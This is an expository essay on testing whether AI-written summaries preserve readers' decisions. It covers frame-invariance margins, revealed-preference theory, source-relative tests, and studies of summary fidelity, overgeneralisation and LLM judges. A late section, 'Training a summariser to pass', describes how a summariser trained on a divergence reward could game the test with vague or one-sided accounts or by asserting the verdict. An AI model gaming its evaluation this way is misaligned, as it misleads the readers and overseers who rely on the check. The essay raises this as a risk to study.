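Lakens's own suggestion for psychologists has a similar drawback. When neither theory nor practical considerations show which effects matter, he recommends setting the margin at the smallest effect that the study has the resources to examine. For a study with 200 managers per version and 80% power, the margin would be about 14 points, and the reordering would pass. Lakens acknowledges that such a result shows that the effect is smaller than one researcher could usefully study, and that others may still care about smaller effects. Researchers testing a theory can run a larger study if they do, but a hospital that relies on a certified summary usually can't.

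The reordering passes at a margin of 14 points but not at 10, so the tester must publish the margin before collecting verdicts. Anyone who reports that an account passed should also state the margin, because every account passes if the margin is wide enough.

### Average, worst case or same decision?

The margin applies to one gap at a time, so a tester with several versions needs a further rule.

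A small *average* divergence is one possible requirement, but it is a poor pass mark for a single account because extra paraphrases can dilute the average. The three rewordings of the hospital account lowered approval by 7 points on average, with a 90% interval from 0.5 to 13.5, so the account would be undecided at a 10-point margin. If the tester adds nine more paraphrases, as in the earlier example, the average drops to 2.5 points, the interval runs from −3.3 to 8.3, and the account passes even though the same loss version is still among the rewordings.

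A *worst-case* rule requires every version to pass its own equivalence test. The hospital account does not pass under this rule because its loss version does not. The tester doesn't need to make each test stricter as the number of tests grows, because an account with even one version at or beyond the margin has at most about a 5% chance of passing them all. However, the rule also makes good accounts less likely to pass. If three harmless versions each have an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, all three will pass only 51% of the time. The chance is somewhat higher when the versions share a reference group, but a tester who adds versions should still add evaluators.

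The third rule requires the *same decision* under every version, whatever the size of the gap. If a hospital board adopts any tool that most of its managers support, a drop in support from 90% to 75% doesn't change the decision, but a drop from 52% to 48% reverses it. This rule suits a reader who has to make one decision with a fixed threshold. However, the result depends heavily on how close the decision was, so a careful account of a borderline tool may fail even though a slanted account of an excellent one will pass.

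The majority verdict can also stay the same when many individual verdicts change. Suppose 15% of managers would keep the tool after reading either version, 45% only after the original, and 40% only after the loss version. The tool would have 60% support after the original and 55% after the loss version, so the board's decision would be the same, even though 85% of the managers would change their verdicts. The same-decision rule is therefore more informative when applied to each evaluator separately.

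### What consistent choices reveal

Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices, which is difficult when those choices depend on how the options are presented. Several economists have proposed relying on the choices that stay the same when the presentation changes.

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, describe a choice as a function c(A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the *frame*. They define a frame as observable information that affects a choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of candidates on a ballot. In the hospital example, A contains keeping and dropping the tool, and f is the version that the manager reads. Keeping ranks above dropping only if the manager chooses to keep the tool in every frame:

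keep ≻ drop if and only if c({keep, drop}, f) = keep for every f

This depends on the frame being irrelevant. Salant and Rubinstein warn against applying their model when it isn't, and give the example of a matchmaker who chooses a man from a group for a particular woman. The woman is formally part of the frame, but a different man may suit a different woman. A tester faces the same problem if a version changes a fact, or if readers can reasonably infer something from its wording.

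With three or more options, someone who ranks tool X above Y and Y above Z must also rank X above Z. Salant and Rubinstein show that this holds under two conditions. First, each frame must lead the person to choose the best option by some complete ordering. Second, if there is a frame in which the person chooses X from one set and a frame in which they choose X from another, there must be a frame in which they choose X from the two sets combined. Neither condition matters for a simple choice between keeping and dropping. Even then, Salant and Rubinstein have reservations about treating the result as a measure of the person's well-being, because they consider choice and well-being separate.

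In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) are more willing to use choices as a guide to welfare. In their terms, a person *unambiguously* chooses X over Y if they never choose Y when X is available, whether the options are a pair or a larger set. If a manager picks tool C over tool A when offered only those two, but picks A when tool B is also on offer, neither A nor C is unambiguously better for that manager.

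Bernheim and Rangel need only weak assumptions. The evidence must cover every finite set of options, at least in principle, and the person must choose something in each situation. These assumptions guarantee that the unambiguous choices never form a circle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice the person made. Where choices conflict, they propose accepting the ambiguity.

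They allow an analyst to exclude some choices from the evidence, such as those made when a person is confused or manipulated. A tester could likewise exclude verdicts on a version with a badly garbled sentence. The reason for excluding a version must not depend on the verdicts, or the tester could discard every inconvenient version. Bernheim later wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that he no longer fully agreed with all his earlier positions, including those in this work, though he still wanted to build on its main ideas.

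Both theories require knowing what one person would choose under every version. A tester can find this out for a language model, but not for managers who each read one version. Goldin and Reck deal with that case, using four assumptions. Applied to the hospital, they are:

- The wording does not change which option a manager really prefers.
- The tester assigns versions to managers at random, or in some other way unrelated to how they would choose.
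- A manager who would give the same verdict after either version really prefers that option.
- The wording sways managers in only one direction, so there are no "frame-defiers".

These assumptions give the earlier estimate that the wording sways 15% of the managers and that about 59% of the rest, the consistent managers, prefer to keep the tool. We don't know what the swayed 15% prefer, so the share of all managers who prefer to keep the tool must lie between 50% and 65%, the approval rates for the two versions. Without the fourth assumption, that share could be anywhere from 15% to 100%, given the data.

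The swayed managers may not have the same preferences as the consistent ones. Goldin and Reck studied pension plans in which some employees had to opt in and others had to opt out. They found that sensitivity to the default was strongly related to preferring to enrol. In the hospital test, managers with little interest in waiting times might be both easier to sway and less keen on the tool.

The first and third assumptions are the most doubtful for AI summaries. A manager with incomplete preferences may have no real preference that could stay the same when the wording changes. Managers can also agree under every version because each version leads them to make the same mistake.

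The worst-case rule with a published margin is the most useful of the three for approving an account that many people will read. It limits how much any tested wording can change the overall verdict, and it doesn't require a theory of what readers really want. The same-decision rule is better for an automated reviewer that has to approve or reject one case at a time.

### After a failure

A tester whose account doesn't pass can ask for a rewrite. For the hospital account, the first repair to try is adding the on-time figure from before the tool arrived. The tester should then write new versions and recruit new managers. The report should give the number of attempts, because a bad account will eventually pass if it is tested enough times. If an account's true divergence is exactly at the margin, each attempt has up to a 5% chance of passing, and ten independent attempts have up to a 40% chance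 of at least one pass.

If the divergence comes from describing a result as a gain or a loss, the writer can give both figures: "Staff saw 540 of the 600 within four hours, and the other 60 waited longer." Medical researchers have studied this remedy most.

The results suggest that showing both frames does not simply lead to a verdict halfway between those each frame produces alone. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, participants read about treatments in terms of survival, mortality or both. One option, surgery, was riskier at the time of treatment but offered a high chance of surviving five years. People who saw survival figures, alone or with mortality figures, were more inclined to choose surgery than those who saw only mortality figures. A systematic review, *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, includes an experiment with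 a similar pattern. Participants who read only the negative frame found the more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable than those who read the positive frame or both.

One explanation is that people who read survival figures already judge much as they would if fully informed, and that mortality figures shown alone distort the choice. Another is that the positive figure outweighs the negative one when people see both. These results can't distinguish the two explanations, so they don't show that the judgment people reach after seeing both frames is the right one.

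Another experiment in the same review had the opposite result. Participants saw either a diagram of survival alone or one that also showed deaths and their causes. Those who saw survival alone were less likely to prefer hormonal therapy combined with chemotherapy to hormonal therapy by itself. The fuller diagram did have a different effect from the positive frame, but it also contained more facts, since a survival rate doesn't show what people die of.

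Presenting both frames, gains and losses, may help people choose in line with their own values. *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions* reports a randomised trial on medication for high blood pressure. It concludes that either frame alone may lead to decisions that conflict with patients' values, with some patients more likely to choose medication they would prefer not to take. It suggests that using both frames may help, particularly in printed and online information for people at low risk. There is little evidence from actual use. *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease*, a review of research on kidney patients, mentions two decision aids that used both frames but does not report how this affected the patients.

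One of the two figures still has to come first, so a tester can check the repaired account by swapping the two halves of the sentence. This replaces the gain/loss comparison with a smaller test of whether order matters.

### What patient decision aids require

Medicine also has a written standard on the subject, the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS). It sets out criteria for judging patient decision aids, which are leaflets, websites and videos that help people choose between treatments. Volk, Lewis and colleagues published the current version, *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, in *The BMJ* in June 2026.

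*International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the criteria and how the organisers agreed on them. The 202 voters came from 26 countries and four groups: policy makers, patients, healthcare professionals and researchers. A change needed 66% agreement in each group.

The criteria have three levels. "Qualifying" criteria define what counts as a decision aid, "essential" criteria reduce the risk of harmful bias, and "enhancing" criteria are desirable but not essential. Presenting probabilities in both positive and negative frames, such as survival and death rates, is only an enhancing criterion. A qualifying criterion requires an aid to describe the benefits and harms of each option, and an essential criterion requires it to show the options' positive and negative features "in a balanced manner". But both requirements concern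 the features of the options, so an aid could meet them and still give an operation's death rate without its survival rate.

Under another enhancing criterion, developers describe how an evaluation showed that undecided patients found the information balanced. This resembles a frame-invariance test because readers, rather than experts, do the judging. But it measures their opinion of the text, and people who find a text balanced may still decide differently after reading another version. A standard for AI summaries could adopt the recommendation to give both sides of a probability and make it essential. It would also need a criterion for the effect on decisions.

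### When the verdict stays unsettled

Sometimes nobody can rewrite the account, because the evaluator is already using it or because every version produces a different result. The tester can then report the range of verdicts. For the hospital, the tester might write that between 50% and 65% of managers would keep the tool, depending on the wording, and give the sampling error for each figure.

A range is better than an average across versions. Goldin and Reck point out that if a referendum's wording affects the vote, giving each wording to half the voters brings the result closer to 50% than it would be among consistent voters alone, which could defeat a proposal that needs a large majority. The effect is small for the hospital, where average approval is 57.5% and 59% of the consistent managers approve. It would be larger if 90% approved after reading one version and 60% after reading the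 other. Average approval would then be 75%, but under the same four assumptions, 86% of the consistent managers would approve.

An automated reviewer usually has to approve or reject, so it can't use a range. Its operator can have it judge every version and accept only a unanimous verdict, in the spirit of Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice. If the verdicts conflict, the case goes to a person, who should read the source rather than another summary. The operator can easily predict this extra work and decide whether it is worthwhile. If a reviewer gives conflicting verdicts on 12 of 100 accounts, people will have to examine those 12. More versions will produce more conflicts, partly through noise, so the operator should first check how many conflicts occur when the reviewer reads the same text each time.

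## What can pass the test and still mislead?

Readers can reach the same verdict from every version of an account and still be misled, because every version omits whatever the original omits. Suppose the hospital's full report mentions that it hired six extra nurses during the scheduling trial. They may be the real reason staff saw 540 of the 600 patients within four hours. If the account omits the extra nurses, so will the paraphrase, the reordering and the loss version, because a certifier would reject any version that added them. Managers could approve of the tool equally often after reading each version, but much less often after reading the full report.

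A *source-relative test* can reveal this problem by comparing the verdict evaluators reach from the summary with the one they reach from the full source.

### Summaries that change investment decisions

The most detailed source-relative test so far comes from finance. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines *information fidelity* as preserving the decision that the source supports. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still have low fidelity.

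Lee and colleagues used 300 sections of quarterly filings in which managers discuss their company's results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, all from S&P 100 companies. With a plain prompt, they had GPT-5.4-mini reduce each text to its 20 most important facts, which cut it to 4–5% of its length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the source or the summary. They estimated the probability that the news pointed to a fall of more than 5% in the share price over the next quarter, a rise of more than 5%, or something in between. The researchers averaged three readings of each text and counted the most likely outcome as the decision.

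The summaries changed 31.5% of the decisions on filings and 24.9% of those on earnings calls. Having the models reread the source changed 7.0% and 5.7%, so noise explains less than a quarter of the changes. Longer summaries didn't solve the problem. In a smaller check on 150 documents, even summaries with 40 facts changed decisions much more often than rereading did.

All the decision-makers were models, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results still need checking against human judgment. An experienced analyst might notice a missing caveat and look it up, whereas the models had instructions to use only the text provided. The main experiments also show only that the summaries led to different decisions, not that the decisions based on the source were good.

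### Missing caveats

To find out what the summaries lost, Lee and colleagues had a model split each source into single facts and label each one as headline, context or boilerplate. *Headline* facts are the main news, such as a rise in sales. *Context* facts affect how to read the headline facts, such as a caveat or a comparison with last year. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries.

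On an earnings call, for example, managers at the defence company Lockheed Martin said they could not yet put a figure on the Golden Dome missile-defence opportunity and could not rule out further problems with older programmes. GPT-5.4-mini's summary presented Golden Dome as one of the main new sources of growth and omitted the warning about older programmes. Gemini's assessment was neutral when based on the source but optimistic when based on this summary. Any faithful rewording of the summary would have kept the optimistic claim and omitted the warning.

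Lee and colleagues then took the summaries that had changed a decision and added back omitted facts. For filings, restoring context brought back the original decision in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for the same number of boilerplate or random facts. For earnings calls, the figures were 33% and 19% to 27%.

This is reasonable evidence that missing context changes decisions, but the labels are biased towards that result. The labelling model was told to judge whether removing a fact would make the decision model read a headline differently, so it selected context facts partly for their expected influence. Most of the changed decisions also did not return to the original, so missing context is at best part of the explanation.

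### Attempts to preserve the decision

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies. One was to prompt the summariser to keep the comparisons and caveats that give each fact its meaning. Another, the Integrator, merged summaries by two models. In a third, Agentic Context Compression, two models wrote summaries using the prompt from the first remedy. An AI agent then searched the source for evidence on the points where the summaries differed, and chose the one that overclaimed less.

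| Method | Decisions changed, filings | Decisions changed, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the source | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Plain prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Context prompt | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Merge two summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Choose between two summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

On filings, the best method beat the plain prompt by 12 points, and the context prompt alone achieved 10.3 points of that gain. The difference between the best method and the context prompt was not statistically significant. Even the best method changed almost three times as many decisions as rereading did.

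It isn't clear why the context prompt worked. Besides asking for context, it told the summariser that a model would make an investment judgment from the summary, and that the summary should lead to the same judgment as the source. The summariser may have kept more caveats, or it may have worked out the likely judgment and picked facts to support it.

### Source-relative tests on AI agents

An AI agent on a long task often works from a summary of its earlier steps, because rereading the full record becomes slow and expensive. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compares what agents do next with the summary and with the full record. At the last decision before a task ended, agents with the full record chose to finish in 66.6% of samples. That fell to 44.6% with a short summary, but rose to 77.2% with a record cut to the same length by dropping the oldest steps.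 The summary's length therefore can't explain why agents using it chose to finish less often. But the decision to finish probably depends mostly on recent steps, which gives an advantage to the cut record, because it keeps those steps word for word.

A tester who finds a gap also needs to know which omission caused it. Dixit, Bastos and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, define the usefulness of an earlier step *s* as

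U(s) = D(P(Y | H) ‖ P(Y | H without s))

Here H is the full record, Y is what the agent does next, and D measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. If removing a step doesn't change what the agent would do, it can be left out. Calculating this exactly would take too long, so Dixit and colleagues have a cheaper model draft several plans and name the earlier steps that each plan relies on.

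In the hospital example, a tester could remove one fact at a time from the report and see which facts change the managers' verdicts when removed. Those facts belong in the account. But this method can miss facts that matter. If the report mentions the extra nurses on two pages, deleting only one mention may not change the verdicts.

### Claims broader than the source

Leaving out a condition can also turn a true claim into an exaggerated one. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped a quantity and referred to a whole category, changed a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

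In one of their examples, the abstract reports that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary calls the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. The summary omits the trial's length and what the drug was compared with, and no certified rewording would add either.

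DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B produced conclusions that were more generalised than those in the abstracts in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. The newest of these models are from early 2025, so the rates may be out of date.

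For medical articles that also had summaries by human experts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. This difference is smaller than the abstract's phrase "nearly five times more likely" suggests. If 40% of the experts' summaries contained such a conclusion, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply 76% of the models' summaries did.

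Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether other evidence justified the broader claims, or whether the claims affected anyone's decision. A change from "did not" to "does not" may make little difference to a doctor, but an unsupported claim that a drug is safe could make a large one. A strict factual-consistency check should catch the unsupported safety claim because the source doesn't entail it, though a lenient check might accept it as a harmless omission of detail.

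### False claims and loaded categories

If the hospital's costs rose 18% but the account gives 8%, every certified version will repeat the error, so the tester still needs a factual-consistency check.

Consistency is poor evidence of truth even when a model writes each answer from scratch. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each factual question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. One detection method treats disagreement between a model's answers as a sign of error. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions when the errors varied, but only 0.46 when they were self-consistent. In the model families they tested, larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

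Different models often make different errors, which is a reason to get summaries from *independent authors*. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This may be partly because Llama 3.1 70B is much larger and contains more knowledge, so two models of similar ability could share more errors.

Independent authors can also expose a category that the original writer took for granted. Suppose a hospital counts patients' requests for help as interruptions. "Nurses reported fewer interruptions" sounds like good news, but it could mean that patients found it harder to get a nurse's attention. Every version would keep the category, and a factual-consistency check would pass it because the report uses the same word. Another author might write "patients asked nurses for help less often", which could lead managers to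 a different verdict.

In Lee and colleagues' study, summaries of the same document by two different models led to the same decision in about 75% of cases on average. Comparing summaries by different authors can therefore reveal many that deserve a closer look, although some of the disagreement is noise. The comparison doesn't show which summary is right, and authors who all rely on the report's opening page may all miss the extra nurses on page 40.

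### Evaluators who ignore the text

Managers who approve of every new tool, whichever version they read, make an account look more stable than it is. Suppose loss wording lowers approval by 15 points among managers who read carefully, but 60% of the managers ignore the text. Overall approval will drop by only 6 points, so the account could pass a test with a 10-point margin if the study is large enough.

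A *directional test*, which checks that the verdict changes when a relevant fact does, can detect when readers ignore the text. In the hospital example, some managers could read that costs rose 40% instead of 8%. If that change lowers approval by 50 points among careful readers, it will lower overall approval by only 20 points when 60% of managers ignore the text.

Changing more than one fact is worthwhile, because a manager who cares only about waiting times may read carefully and still not react to a change in costs. If the account's real readers also skim, low divergence in the test correctly predicts low divergence in practice, but it doesn't show that the account is well written.

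Models used as evaluators often fail to change their verdicts when they should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports an experiment in which seven models judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The models kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of edits that human annotators agreed had made a claim stronger or broader. Strengthening a quantifier, such as from "some" to "most", changed 44.5% of verdicts, while removing a hedge changed 21.0%. Such evaluators would miss many of the exaggerations that Peters and Chin-Yee found in summaries.

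The paper also points out that a judge that always gives the same answer would score perfectly on invariance and zero on sensitivity, so the two scores need to be read together. A judge's sensitivity also depends on where the researchers set the cutoff between verdicts, so they compared the models at a similar level of invariance.

Evaluators can also respond to facts and still be swayed by wording. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, and at least 99% of those changes were from unsafe to safe. Yet moving an exception to a different place in the policy, which should have had no effect, changed about 6% to 9% of verdicts.

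### One-sided accounts and changed values

An account can be so one-sided that almost nobody disagrees with it. Suppose it reports the shorter waits and grateful patients but leaves out the costs, and 99% of managers approve. Changing the wording would then have little visible effect. On the bell-curve model used earlier for framing effects, a change that lowers approval from 65% to 50% would lower it from 99% only to about 97%. The account would pass the test easily, largely because it leaves out the costs.

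A rating scale can show a shift that a yes-or-no decision hides, since a manager who moves from 10 to 8 may still approve. A directional test may also raise suspicion if a large change to the on-time figure barely affects approval. But an honest account of an excellent tool could produce the same results, and only a comparison with the source can distinguish it from a misleading one.

The content of an account may also change what its readers care about. If every version describes a nurse's exhaustion in detail, managers may start to give staff welfare more weight than costs. Every version would have this effect, so the verdicts wouldn't diverge. This shift isn't necessarily a fault, because the managers may have overlooked staff welfare before.

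A tester can measure such a change by asking managers how large a cost increase they would accept for a given improvement in nurses' working conditions. One group would answer after reading the account, another after reading the source, and a third without reading either. If both groups of readers differ from the third group in the same way, the facts of the case probably caused the difference. If only those who read the account differ, its choice of facts or its wording probably changed their priorities.

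### Training a summariser to pass

Developers could train a summariser by rewarding it for accounts with low divergence. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it could easily teach the wrong behaviour. The summariser could learn to write "the hospital tried a scheduling tool and reported several results", which gives readers nothing to react to. It could also drop every figure that can be stated as either a gain or a loss, or write the one-sided accounts just described.

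Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when training models to be factual in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Rewarding only the share of true claims led to much shorter and less detailed answers, since an answer with one safe fact scores as well as an answer with 50 correct ones. Rewarding detail as well did not fully solve the problem. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

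The researchers' solution was to reward three things together:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number, so the first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise, which discourages irrelevant facts. The constants λ and μ set the weights. Across six benchmarks, the trained model's rate of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and its answers became 23% more detailed.

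A summariser's reward could likewise combine low divergence with coverage of the important facts and agreement with the verdict from the source. But the summariser could game agreement too, by working out the verdict and writing "the evidence clearly favours keeping the tool", with a few facts added for show. Lee and colleagues' context prompt, which asks for a summary that leads to the same judgment as the source, encourages this to some degree even without training. A directional test could expose such a summary. If the tester cuts the on-time figure from 540 to 300 and managers still follow the recommendation, the verdict depends little on the facts. Developers should keep some of these tests out of training, so that the summariser can't learn to pass them all.

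### What each check can detect

| Check | What the tester compares | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-invariance | Verdicts on versions of one account | Effects of wording and order | Omissions and false claims that all versions share |
| Factual consistency | The account's claims with the source | False or exaggerated claims | Omissions, and true claims that mislead |
| Source-relative test | Verdicts on the account and the source | Omissions, errors and wording that change the verdict | Slant in the source, and errors that cancel out |
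| Directional test | Verdicts before and after a relevant fact changes | Inattentive evaluators, and accounts that fix the verdict regardless of the facts | False or missing facts |
| Independent authors | Accounts of one source by different writers | One writer's errors, omissions and categories | Errors and omissions that the writers share |

### Does a source-relative test make frame-invariance redundant?

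A source-relative test checks whether a summary leads to the same verdict as its source. It covers omissions, errors and wording at once, and it compares the summary with something more authoritative than a reworded version of itself. If a summary passes, it may seem pointless to ask whether rewording it would change the verdict. When the source is short and available, the source-relative test is the more informative of the two.

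But the source has a frame too, and an account can pass on the influence of the source's wording. Suppose the hospital's report also states that staff saw 90% of patients on time. If 65% of managers approve of the tool whether they read the report or the account, the source-relative gap is zero, even though approval would fall to 50% if the account instead reported the 10% who waited longer.

Different parts of one source can also leave different impressions. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields a model rated a paper's main result as stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion. The study used one model and a few journals from a single publisher, but it shows that the verdict from the source can depend on which part the evaluator reads.

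The full source does not always give the better verdict. Lee and colleagues tested their summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. The correlation between forecasts and actual returns was 8.3% higher with their best summaries than with the original documents. They give only relative improvements, so it's hard to know how much this matters. Dixit and colleagues report that agents' task completion rate was up to 8.9 percentage points higher with a shortened record than with the full one. Irrelevant material can apparently distract an evaluator, so a summary that changes the verdict may have improved it.

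An account can also produce the same verdict as the report because two errors cancel out. If omitting the extra nurses raises approval by 10 points and loss wording lowers it by 10, approval will be the same for both. Comparing differently worded versions would reveal the effect of the wording, but a writer who then fixed only the wording would leave approval 10 points too high because of the omission.

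In practice, many sources are too long for enough people to read. A 10-point margin requires about 390 evaluators per text. If the hospital's report takes two hours to read, the source alone would take 780 hours of managers' time, compared with about six and a half hours for an account that takes a minute. Many of the managers would skim the report, which would make their verdicts a poor standard for judging the account. Models can read the whole report without using managers' time, but their verdicts may differ from people's. A less time-consuming alternative is to have two or three experts read the report and list the facts that could change the decision, then check whether the account includes them. This would probably catch the omission of the extra nurses, as long as the experts recognise that staffing matters.
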